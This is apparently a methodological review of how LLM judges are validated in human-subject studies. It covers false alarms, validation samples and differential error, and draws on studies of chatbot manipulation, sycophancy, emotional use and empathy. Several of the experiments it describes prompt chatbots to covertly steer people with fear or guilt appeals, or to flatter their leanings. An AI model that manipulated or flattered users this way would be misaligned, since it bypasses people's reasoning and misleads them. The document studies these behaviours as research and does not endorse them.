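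Even if the judge clearly outperformed laypeople, that wouldn't show it is stable, because one round of expert labels doesn't test whether the judge would give the same ratings again. It is also doubtful that the judge is "conservative". A conservative judge can miss many cues but should rarely flag a reply that has none, and people rejected 30% of this judge's flags on the challenge set.

The two checks on the challenge set also make the judge's accuracy of 0.573 hard to interpret. It is a bad result if lay labels are good enough to measure accuracy. But laypeople barely agree with experts, so if experts are the right standard, it is only weak evidence about the judge. Discounting the lay labels would leave the team with very little evidence about borderline cases.

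The low figures don't show that the judge is poor overall, either, because raters agree less when only difficult items remain.

#### Cues that the judge missed

A challenge set made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge flagged can show how many flags are wrong, but not how many cues the judge missed, because replies the earlier version failed to flag never entered the set. The only misses in the set are replies that the old version flagged and the new one cleared. If both versions miss polite appeals to guilt, the set looks the same whether the experiment contained ten of them or a thousand.

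The judge could have missed many cues because it left most replies unflagged. Suppose there were 6,000 replies under non-explicit steering. At a rate of 8.8%, the judge would have flagged 528 and cleared 5,472. If 1% of the cleared replies contain a cue, the judge missed 55. If 5% do, it missed 274, about a third of all the manipulative replies even if every flag was correct.

Telling these cases apart would require people to read replies that the judge had cleared. In a random sample of 300 cleared replies, they would find about 3 cues in the first case and about 15 in the second. Reading the sample would take one careful reader two or three days, and the team would learn more about the 8.8% from it than from another round of labels on flagged replies. Reading samples of both flagged and cleared replies would also let the team correct the estimate statistically.

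The sample should cover both steering conditions. Akbulut and colleagues give one set of accuracy figures for the judge, but manipulation may be more blatant under explicit instructions and so easier to detect. If so, the judge would miss a larger share of cues under non-explicit steering, and the reported gap between 30.3% and 8.8% would be larger than the true one.

### The OpenAI and MIT study of emotional use

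False alarms accumulate across cues in the DeepMind study and across messages in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The ChatGPT study analysed over 3 million conversations on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a randomised trial in which 981 people completed 28 days of daily ChatGPT use. The trial produced 31,857 conversations by text or voice.

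Phang and colleagues used 25 LLM prompts, which they call classifiers. Five are for identifying broad themes across a whole conversation: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. The other twenty are for identifying specific behaviour by the user, by ChatGPT or in an exchange between the two, such as ChatGPT using a pet name like "honey" or "sweetie". The researchers told the LLM to ignore fiction that the user wanted help writing, and to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

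To save computation, the team linked each specific classifier to one or more broad ones and ran it only if at least one of those returned "yes". Otherwise, they recorded a "no". This makes sense for millions of conversations that are mostly about things like homework and spreadsheets, but the specific classifier can't recover conversations that the broad ones miss. If the broad classifiers let through 80% of the conversations that contain a pet name, and the specific one detects 90% of those, together they find only 72%. They could easily miss a chatbot that says "sweetie" while explaining a recipe.

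#### Why long conversations collect more flags

In the trial, the specific classifiers rated individual messages or exchanges, and a conversation counted as positive if any one of them was positive. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of clean messages, and that its errors are independent. For a clean conversation with *n* messages,

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

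If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of clean messages and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in 5% of clean conversations with 5 messages, 39% of those with 50, and 63% of those with 100.

The rule also makes real cues easier to detect. A classifier that recognises only half of all affectionate messages will still flag 97% of conversations that contain five of them. Longer conversations can contain more such messages, so this effect also depends on length.

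A main finding of the study is that people who used ChatGPT more had more emotional cues in their conversations, but heavier users also tended to have longer conversations. If light users wrote 5 messages per conversation and heavy users wrote 50, all with no emotional cues, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages would flag heavy users' conversations eight times as often. The actual inflation was probably much smaller, because errors tend to cluster (a phrase that misleads the classifier once is likely to do so again in the same conversation) and the broad classifiers screen out many neutral conversations first.

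Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and test an adjusted score. It is the chance of finding at least one flag in *K* messages drawn at random from the conversation. If *m* of the *N* messages have a flag, and *N* is at least *K*,

adjusted score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Shorter conversations keep the original score of 0 or 1. Take *K* = 10 and a conversation of 50 messages. One flagged message gives a score of 0.20 where the original rule gives 1, and five flagged messages give 0.69.

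The adjustment works well against independent false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per message, a 50-message conversation with no real cues now scores 9.6% on average, the same as a 10-message one. However, the score now measures how densely cues occur instead of whether any occurred. The original measure may be better when a single remark matters, such as a user saying they can't cope without the chatbot.

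With adjusted scores, heavier users still had more emotional cues, although the heaviest users scored lower relative to everyone else than they did with unadjusted scores. So conversation length doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern. Phang and colleagues report unadjusted scores by default because those are easier to interpret. A companion paper on the same trial, by Fang and colleagues (2025), uses the share of messages flagged. False alarms don't inflate that measure in longer conversations, and it is just as easy to understand.

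For the platform data, each classifier instead read a whole conversation in a single query. This avoids adding up separate decisions, but rates from the platform and the trial aren't directly comparable as a result. The platform analysis also focused on voice conversations, but the classifiers read only the transcripts, which preserve words such as pet names but not a tender or impatient tone of voice.

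#### Checking ratings when nobody reads the conversations

Phang and colleagues validated each classifier on a small set of internal examples and report no accuracy figures. They acknowledge that the classifiers sometimes make mistakes, and describe the results as descriptive statistics of usage patterns. They also cite survey responses as outside evidence for the classifiers, since people who called ChatGPT a friend triggered them more often. That comparison covered only about 400 users, and it can't show which of the 25 classifiers are accurate.

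The lack of a human check on the platform conversations was partly deliberate. The team ran about 36 million classifications without anyone reading the conversations, and kept only the resulting labels. For conversations about loneliness or self-doubt, this protects privacy better than a team of human raters would. But it also means that nobody can read a flagged conversation to check the flag, or notice that a prompt keeps producing wrong labels for sarcasm.

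One can also overstate the gain, because a label such as "potentially dependent" is sensitive information about a person. Phang and colleagues linked the labels to internal user identifiers so that they could follow people over time. They report that they used the identifiers only to connect labels with survey answers, and not with any other data about the user.

Participants in the study's trial explicitly agreed to the analysis of their individual data, but for the platform analysis the team relied on OpenAI's policy on user data. Phang and colleagues argue that users should opt in to experiments on emotional well-being, but the platform analysis only observed existing behaviour. It is at least debatable whether a general data policy is enough when a company infers how lonely its users are.

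The researchers could have used the trial to check the classifiers for both halves of the study while respecting privacy. The trial's participants had consented, so the researchers could have asked them for permission to let people rate a few hundred of their conversations, then compared the classifiers' labels with those ratings. The results wouldn't apply perfectly to the other half, because many trial participants were talking about set topics, but they would still be better evidence than a handful of internal examples.

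University researchers who use a commercial judge send their participants' conversations to another company, which OpenAI did not have to do. Telling participants that "no human will read your messages" may then be true but omit something they would want to know. A consent form should say that an AI model will process the conversation, which company runs it, and that researchers will read a sample to check the ratings.

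### Smaller checks in other experiments

Other experiments have checked their judges more simply, usually by correlating their ratings with human ratings on a sample. For comparison, the table includes Frantzi and colleagues' study of conversations about feminism.

| Study | What the judge rated | Texts in the human check | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Eight manipulative cues in each reply | Clear examples, plus up to 100 flagged replies per cue | Accuracy 0.948 and 0.573 |
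| Phang and colleagues | 25 emotional cues in 31,857 trial conversations and over 3 million others | A small internal set | No accuracy figures |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Number and accuracy of factual claims in 668,823 messages | 198 messages | Correlations of 0.87 and 0.84 |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Arguments, agreement and flattery in 10,019 conversations | A random subset | High correlations on all three |
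| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Chatbot conversations | 17 conversations | Correlation of 0.57 |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Six rhetorical techniques and sycophancy in 452 conversations | 19 conversations | 89.5% agreement on three techniques |

#### Fact-checking political arguments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK. GPT-4o then extracted 466,769 factual claims from the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Both steps took place in 2025 and used models that are now well out of date.

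Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in each of 198 of the messages and rated the claims' accuracy without relying on GPT-4o's list of claims. The average of their two counts correlated with GPT-4o's count at 0.87, and the average of their accuracy scores correlated with GPT-4o's score at 0.84.

Hackenburg and colleagues chose the 198 messages to spread the number of claims evenly from 0 to 10 and their accuracy evenly from 0 to 100. Unlike a set of flagged replies, this sample included messages in which GPT-4o had found few or no claims, so the fact-checkers could find claims it had missed. It also included enough inaccurate messages to test the judge on them, which a random sample might not have done, since 81% of all the claims counted as accurate.

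However, an even spread of scores raises the correlation. If the fact-checkers' score for a message is the judge's score plus a random error, and the judge's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 (a standard deviation of about 29), a correlation of 0.84 implies a typical error of about 19 points. If most scores in the full dataset are closer together, with a standard deviation of 15, the same errors would give a correlation of only 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues could have avoided this problem by weighting the 198 messages to match the full dataset, or by also reporting the typical difference in points between the judge and the fact-checkers.

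A more important limitation is that all 198 messages came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the most striking accuracy results compare different models. For example, a GPT-4o version from March 2025 was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. The validation supports this comparison only if the judge is equally accurate on both versions' messages. If the newer version made more claims that were too obscure to confirm easily by searching, the judge might have rated some of them too low. Drawing the 198 messages from several models would have tested this without adding more messages.

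#### Confirming that a chatbot was sycophantic

Researchers also use judges to confirm that an experiment changed what it was meant to change. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 Americans make economic decisions, such as how much of a small sum to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and before some of their decisions they talked with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The chatbot had either a baseline prompt or one that told it to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The researchers needed evidence that the second prompt made the chatbot more sycophantic.

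The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, at temperature 0. It received a list of arguments for and against each decision and marked which ones the chatbot had raised. The lists contained 201 arguments in total, across 30 kinds of decision. For a task that offered paid work, one argument in favour was the high implied hourly wage, and one against was boredom. The researchers, not the judge, then calculated how sycophantic each conversation was from the balance between arguments that supported the participant's leaning and those that opposed it.

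| Chatbot's prompt | Supporting arguments raised | Opposing arguments raised | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 40% | 26% | 14 points |
| More sycophantic | 45% | 15% | 29 points |

These percentages follow from the regression that Conlon and Schwardmann report, averaged over participants who leaned in either direction. Their headline figures, 29 and 59 percentage points, are about twice the gaps in the table because they add together the gaps for the two directions. By either measure, the baseline chatbot was already sycophantic, and the second prompt roughly doubled the effect.

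This design protects against several of the errors that affect direct ratings. Claude only has to check whether the chatbot mentioned a specific argument, such as the hourly wage, rather than form an overall impression of how sycophantic it was. If Claude wrongly credits the chatbot with an argument in 5% of the conversations where it is absent, regardless of which way the participant was leaning, both percentages rise by a similar amount and the gap between them changes little. The chatbot wrote about 168 words per conversation with the baseline prompt and 161 with the sycophantic one, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the difference.

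A remaining problem is that participants influence what a chatbot says. Someone who raises many arguments for keeping the money will have a conversation full of them, even with a neutral chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore also had the judge rate the chatbot's first replies to 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each of the 30 decisions. On their doubled measure, the gap was 23 points with the baseline prompt and 66 with the sycophantic one. No participant took part in these exchanges, so the difference must come from the prompts.

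Claude also rated agreement and flattery from 1 to 9, and research assistants answered the same questions as the judge for a random subset of conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann report strong correlations between the human and LLM ratings, both across the two chatbot conditions and within each one. The correlations within each condition are more informative. Ratings from a judge that could only distinguish the two prompts would still correlate with human ratings across the whole dataset, because both would be higher in the sycophantic condition, but they would not correlate within a single condition.

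A successful check of this kind shows that the chatbot became more sycophantic, but not that nothing else changed. A chatbot that agrees more may also state fewer facts or ask fewer questions, and these changes could also affect what participants decide. Researchers can use a judge to help check for such changes by having it rate a few qualities that the prompt wasn't meant to change.

Conlon and Schwardmann used a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, to score how engaged and on-topic each participant was. The half of participants with the higher average scores received an extra $0.25. The researchers told participants in advance that they would evaluate the conversations. The bonus is small, but a rating error can cost an individual participant money, and averaging over thousands of conversations doesn't correct that loss. If a judge scores people who write in a second language or a dialect as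 less engaged, those people will systematically receive less. Studies with larger bonuses should have a person review at least the scores close to the cutoff.

#### Checks on fewer than 20 conversations

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) checked its judge against human ratings on 17 conversations and found a correlation of 0.57. If each conversation counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.82, so the judge could be close to useless or about as good as the one in the political persuasion study. With 198 conversations, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.47 to 0.66.

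Small checks are common because reading whole conversations is slow, but the work is often modest compared with the rest of the study. At ten minutes per conversation, two people could each rate 100 conversations in about 17 hours. A team that has recruited hundreds of participants can usually find that time. If it can't, rating single messages from many conversations is better than rating every message in a few, because messages from the same conversation tend to be similar and so provide less independent evidence.

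## Whether judged properties predict what participants feel and do

An LLM judge that agrees with human raters rates a conversation much as other outside observers do. But participants bring their own opinions, moods and expectations to the conversation, and may react in ways that no observer would predict.

A judge's rating measures a text directly, but it can at best predict what the reader feels and does. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that her children will thank her for starting a pension. A judge can rate whether the text appeals to guilt, but only she can report whether she felt guilty, and only her later choices show whether she started a pension. She might feel guilty and do nothing, or start the pension without feeling guilty.

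### Manipulative cues and changes of mind

Akbulut and colleagues collected evidence on all three in their manipulation study. The judge found cues in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The table shows how participants in the same public policy experiments responded, alongside a comparison group who read information cards.

| Outcome | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
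| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief grew much stronger (people neutral or already leaning the chatbot's or cards' way) | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Changed sides (people leaning the other way) | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave up part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The chatbot was more persuasive than the cards on the first three outcomes, but none of the four differences between the steering conditions was statistically significant. In finance and health, explicit steering produced significantly more change than non-explicit steering on three of eight outcomes. For example, 55% of participants who had preferred the other health supplement switched under explicit steering, compared with 41% under non-explicit steering. The judge didn't rate those conversations, so it is unclear whether manipulative cues caused the difference.

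The public policy results don't rule out an effect of the cues. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between conditions in the share of people who changed sides runs from about −2 to 10 percentage points. Many participants under non-explicit steering probably saw a cue too. With five replies per conversation and cues spread independently across replies, 37% of them would see at least one, compared with 84% under explicit steering. If seeing a cue raised a person's chance of changing sides by 10 points, the conditions would differ by only about 5 points, which a study of this size would detect about a third of the time.

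The instructions may also have changed more than the number of cues. A chatbot that uses its reply to frighten someone may leave out a fact that would have persuaded them. The cues could then work and still produce no overall difference.

Participants noticed little difference between the two versions. Their average rating of the chatbot as balanced and objective fell from 3.70 to 3.50 on a five-point scale, and their ratings of its helpfulness were almost identical. Both versions secretly argued for one side, so even the lower rating was generous. However, none of the eight questions about the chatbot asked whether it had made participants feel guilty, afraid or pressured.

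### Why fear and guilt went with less change

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether the cues in a participant's conversation correlated with that participant's outcomes. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. Maligning other groups and sowing doubt about the participant's environment (such as the news media) were associated with more change in both. They revised these results after finding a data filtering error, and did not correct for the number of tests. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, of which one or two would be significant by chance.

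If the pattern is real, fear and guilt appeals may backfire because people notice and resent them. The judge may also have misread some replies. Random mistakes would weaken a correlation without reversing it, but mistakes that vary with the topic could reverse it. The policies included facial recognition by police and work requirements for Medicaid, where an honest argument may have to mention serious risks. A judge that mistakes these warnings for fear appeals would flag more replies on alarming topics, and people may be harder to persuade on those topics.

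Another possibility is that resistant participants provoke the cues. In the following invented example, the chatbot uses fear appeals more often when someone resists. The appeals have no effect, so 60% of open-minded people and 20% of resistant people change their minds whether or not the chatbot uses them.

| | Open-minded people who changed | Resistant people who changed | All who changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
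| Fear appeal | 12 of 20 | 12 of 60 | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| No fear appeal | 48 of 80 | 8 of 40 | 56 of 120 (47%) |

Fear appeals seem to reduce persuasion by 17 points. But even if they actually raised everyone's chance of changing their mind by 10 points, people would still change their minds less often in conversations with fear appeals (40%) than in those without (47%).

Some evidence suggests that the other party's behaviour affects how often the chatbot uses cues. When a second language model played the participant, the judge flagged 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with people. Akbulut and colleagues think the likely reason is that real and simulated participants behave differently. They were also able to prompt the chatbot more aggressively when no real person was involved, which may explain part of the difference.

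Using only cues from the chatbot's first reply would reduce this problem, because the participant has had little chance to resist by then. A better test would randomly assign some conversations to include fear appeals and others to avoid them, and use the judge to check that the chatbot complied. Explicit steering was similar, but it covered a whole list of tactics at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any single cue.

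### Factual claims and attitude change

The persuasion study comes closer to this design. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts, such as instructions to tell stories, make moral arguments or provide facts. Resistant participants should therefore have been about equally common under each prompt.

Prompts that led to more factual claims, as counted by GPT-4o, were also more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.76. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more attitude change. The prompt that emphasised facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible.

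This is better evidence that a judged property predicts what happens to participants, but the correlation is across prompts, not individual conversations. There are only eight prompts, so its 95% interval is wide, from 0.05 to 0.99. Prompts that produce more claims may also produce longer or more confident replies, and that length or confidence could be what persuades people.

The number of claims doesn't seem to explain all of the persuasion. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. This increased attitude change by 2.3 points among open models but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points.

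The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A team that expected outputs with higher judged accuracy to be more persuasive would therefore have got the direction wrong.

### Empathy as observers see it

An LLM judge's empathy scores can predict which conversations other people prefer. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people comforted a chatbot that played someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a parent with cancer. GPT-4o scored each participant on three helpful behaviours, such as validating emotions, and three unhelpful ones, such as giving unsolicited advice. Subtracting the unhelpful scores from the helpful ones gave a total between −12 and 12.

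The team then recruited 183 new participants. Each saw ten pairs of these conversations and chose the one in each pair that "would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard". By mistake, 34 participants got the same set of pairs, so the main analysis kept only one of those 34 people, leaving 150 participants.

| Gap between the judge's scores | Chose the higher-scored conversation | Estimate from a curve fitted to all 1,500 choices |
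| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 51% | 51% |
| 5 points | 73% | 65% |
| 10 points | 93% | 79% |

People clearly preferred the higher-scored version when the gap in the judge's scores was large, but not when it was one point. This matters for the study's main result, that feedback from an AI coach raised scores by about 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues estimate that observers would prefer the coached version about two thirds of the time, but the fitted curve suggests 58%.

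GPT-4o was both the coach and the judge, so participants could have raised their scores by learning what GPT-4o rates highly, without seeming more empathic to anyone else. The human choices are a useful check on this. But the people who made them were outside observers, and the "person" with the problem was a language model, so the study can't show whether anyone felt more heard.

In the same group's 2025 study of supportive conversations, recipients' ratings agreed more with crowdworkers' ratings than with experts'. A judge that rates like an expert could therefore predict poorly how supported the recipient felt. To test this directly, researchers could have two people talk, ask the recipient how heard they felt, and compare the answer with the judge's score.

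### Emotional cues and users' own reports

Phang and colleagues compared what users said about themselves with the cues OpenAI's classifiers found in their conversations. Among about 400 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, those who called the chatbot a friend triggered the classifiers more often, including the ones for affectionate language, seeking support and attributing human qualities to the chatbot.

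Some of this overlap is unsurprising given how the team defined the cues. The prompt for affectionate language lists "You're a great friend" as an example. A user who writes this to ChatGPT and then agrees in a survey that it is a friend has said much the same thing twice. The result is evidence that the classifiers detect how users talk to ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that emotional cues predict well-being.

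The 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT measured well-being with questionnaires on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. The heaviest users had more emotional cues in their conversations and reported increases in dependence and problematic use. However, people who were lonelier at the start also had more emotional cues in their conversations, so a participant's emotional state may have influenced the conversation, as resistance may have in the manipulation study.

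The random assignment of voices is more informative. An engaging voice led ChatGPT to produce more emotional cues than a neutral voice did, but users' messages did not clearly become more emotional.

### Expectations and the quality of the work

Users' ratings also depend on what they have heard about a chatbot. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Before starting, participants saw a page that described a model from the same family. The description was accurate for a third of participants, oversold the model for another third (for example, by presenting GPT-3.5 as GPT-5), and undersold it for the rest.

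Participants used the model to recreate a picture, write a job application message, and invent funny phrases from sets of initials. GPT-5 scored the finished work from 1 to 5 on four criteria per task, and the researchers averaged the scores from three runs.

Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and the undersold group at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The description also seemed to affect how people worked. On the task with initials, the undersold group sent fewer, longer messages than the oversold group and built more on the model's suggestions. But the judged quality of the work depended on the model's true capability, and the description had no significant effect on it.

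Morabito and colleagues then tested which factors predicted changes in participants' opinions of the model. The table shows standardised coefficients, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
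| Gain in confidence working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for quality is statistically significant, while the other four are. Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' evaluations reflect expectations more than performance.

The contrast comes partly from the method of measurement. Someone who has just said that a model exceeded their expectations will probably also raise their opinion of it. Both answers come from the same person in the same session, so that person's mood and habit of choosing high or low numbers affect both. The quality scores come from a separate judge, so they don't share these influences.

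The quality scores were also noisy. For each task, three people from the researchers' lab rated 54 pieces of work without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which model had helped. Overall, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.30 with the three raters' average, the same as the typical correlation between two raters. Morabito and colleagues take this to mean that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

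But this comparison flatters the judge, because an average of three ratings is easier to match than one person's. If three raters correlate with each other at *r*, a fourth rater of the same kind should correlate with their average at about

3*r* / √(3 + 6*r*)

| Task | Between two raters | Expected for a fourth rater | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Job message | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
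| Funny phrases | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The judge did slightly better than another person would have on the picture task, which had a target to compare with, and about half as well as a person on the other two. Across all three tasks, these figures suggest that the judge's scores would correlate at roughly 0.4 with the average rating of a very large panel. A true correlation of 0.3 between quality and changes in opinion would then appear as only 0.12, close to the table's 0.11 for intelligence. Averaging across tasks probably makes the overall score somewhat more accurate than the 0.4 suggests. Still, the study can't rule out that participants responded to quality differences the judge missed.

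The judge, GPT-5, may also have favoured models from its own family. On average, it scored work done with GPT models 0.33 points higher than the human raters did (3.85 against 3.52), and work done with Claude models 0.16 points higher (3.56 against 3.40). The difference between these gaps isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it is about as large as the 0.15-point lead that GPT-5 gave the GPT family across the whole study, so that lead is weak evidence that the GPT models were better. The findings about expectations are less vulnerable to this possible bias, because overselling and underselling were equally common in both families.

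### When users and the judge disagree

When participants' reports and a judge's ratings disagree, which to trust depends on what the study claims. In the empathy-training study, 74% of participants said they had encouraged their partner to say more "quite a bit" or "very much", but the judge gave a comparably high rating to only 18%. Such encouragement is visible in the text, and in the same group's earlier study a judge agreed closely with experts about it. The judge's ratings are therefore probably more reliable here than the participants' memories, although having someone reread a sample of the conversations would be a sensible check.

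If a participant says that a chatbot made them feel understood, a low empathy score from a judge doesn't make that untrue. But the participant's answer can still be a misleading measure of the chatbot, because it may reflect politeness or what they had heard about the chatbot beforehand. Researchers who compare chatbots should therefore describe them identically, hide their names, and ask participants about their expectations before the study starts. Morabito and colleagues also recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring expectations.

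Participants' explanations of what changed their minds can be unreliable, because people may not notice manipulation or may not want to admit that it worked. Comparing randomly assigned groups gives better evidence of an effect than either these explanations or a judge's count of cues.

The count of manipulative cues can matter even when it doesn't predict what participants feel or do. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation is harmful in itself, whether or not it succeeds, because it bypasses a person's ability to reason. On that view, the higher rate of cues under explicit steering is a finding about the chatbot's conduct, provided the judge's labels are accurate, but it doesn't show that the chatbot successfully manipulated more people.

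## How rating errors change a study's conclusions

An experiment usually reports a difference between conditions, such as how much more often a chatbot manipulates people under one prompt than under another. Errors in an LLM judge's ratings can make that difference too small or too large, reverse it, or create one where none exists. Which of these happens depends more on whether the judge makes the same errors in both conditions than on how many errors it makes.

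### From errors to effects

Suppose a judge labels each reply as manipulative or not. The replies it flags include manipulative ones that it catches and harmless ones that it misreads, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative in the control condition and 30% in the treatment condition, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 in both. In the control condition, the judge correctly flags 16% of all replies (0.8 × 20%) and wrongly flags 8% (0.1 × 80%), for an observed rate of 24%. In the treatment condition, it correctly flags 24% and wrongly flags 7%, for an observed rate of 31%. The measured effect is therefore 7 percentage points, while the true effect is 10.

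*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that when a judge's error rates are the same in every condition, the observed effect is the true effect multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.7. The direction stays correct as long as the judge does better than guessing, so the main problem is lower statistical power. With one reply per participant, a study needs about 290 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the true rise from 20% to 30%, but about 630 to detect the observed rise from 24% to 31%.

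Now suppose that replies in the treatment condition are longer, so the judge has more text to misread and its specificity there falls to 0.8. This is differential error, and it can distort the results much more. The last row of the table shows another form, in which manipulation in the treatment condition is subtler and the judge's sensitivity falls instead.

| Judge's errors in the treatment condition | True rates (control, treatment) | Observed rates | True effect | Observed effect |
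| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as in the control condition | 20%, 30% | 24%, 31% | 10 points | 7 points |
| Specificity 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 20%, 30% | 24%, 38% | 10 points | 14 points |
| Specificity 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 20%, 20% | 24%, 32% | 0 points | 8 points |
| Sensitivity 0.5 instead of 0.8 | 20%, 30% | 24%, 22% | 10 points | −2 points |

Collecting more replies doesn't remove a false effect, but it does narrow the confidence interval, which makes the effect look more certain. For the false effect in the third row, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 12 points with 1,000 replies per condition and from about 7 to 9 with 10,000.

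Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a judge's errors will bias a comparison between conditions. The judge in the third row rates 84% of replies correctly but produces a false effect. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8 in both conditions rates only 78% correctly, but it correctly finds no difference.

Small effects are especially vulnerable to rating errors. In an example from Schultzberg, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for one version of a product and 0.87 for the other, which makes a true improvement of 2 points appear as a decline of 0.25 points. Detecting that gap in sensitivity would take almost 1,800 true cases from each version, far more than most teams ask people to label.

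The same problem affects graded scores. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that the estimated effect can be wrong even if the average rating error is zero. If a judge scores treatment conversations half a point too high and control conversations half a point too low, the estimated difference between them is a full point too high. In the study of users' expectations, GPT-5's scores were off by different amounts for work done with GPT and Claude models, which could distort a comparison in the same way. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats ratings that are one step off as less harmful than larger errors. That is reasonable for a single rating, but one-step errors can still distort a comparison if they are all too high in one condition.

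### Accurate judges with misleading results

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of whether a drug causes a side effect and found that a more accurate labeller can give a worse estimate of the effect. The simulation used 10,000 patient records and a true effect of 1.0 (in log odds). A labeller that made random mistakes in 15% of records produced an estimate of 0.62. A second labeller was 93.6% accurate but missed 25% of the side effects among treated patients and only 1% among the others, and its estimate was 0.37. A third was 93.8% accurate but missed 3% of the side effects among treated patients and 30% among the others, and its estimate was 1.43.

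In a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 schoolchildren, trained people scored the children's essays, and the programme's standardised effect on social studies writing was 0.44. In a reanalysis, eight LLMs scored the same essays. Every model's scores showed a positive effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Scores from gpt-oss-120b had the highest correlation with the human scores (0.73), yet they gave a smaller effect than scores from Gemma 3 27B, whose correlation was 0.65. If the human scores are correct and the models' errors are random, each model's estimate should be roughly 0.44 multiplied by its correlation, which is about 0.32 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.29 for Gemma. Random error could therefore explain much of the shrinkage, but not why Gemma's estimate was larger than gpt-oss-120b's.

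Differential error can also reverse the direction of a real difference. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Two judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's, and their uncorrected results showed Qwen ahead, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) is closer to research on sycophancy. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then received a follow-up message. Some messages neutrally asked the model to reconsider, while others expressed certainty that the model knew the answer. An automatic scorer, which used fixed rules and an LLM judge for unclear cases, labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim.

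On 288 responses, the scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt (38 responses) to 33.3% under another (21 responses). Crayton's tests don't establish that the false-alarm rates differ. A direct check on 300 matched cases is more informative. It compared the scorer with a reference rater, another LLM called Mistral Large 3. Expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims over the neutral message by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, according to the reference rater. Because the reference rater is also an LLM, the check shows that the result depends on the rater, but not which rater is right.

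### Wrong conclusions in 37 labelling tasks

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a study's conclusion changes when LLM labels replace the reference labels, most of which came from people. It uses 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. In one, the labeller decides whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

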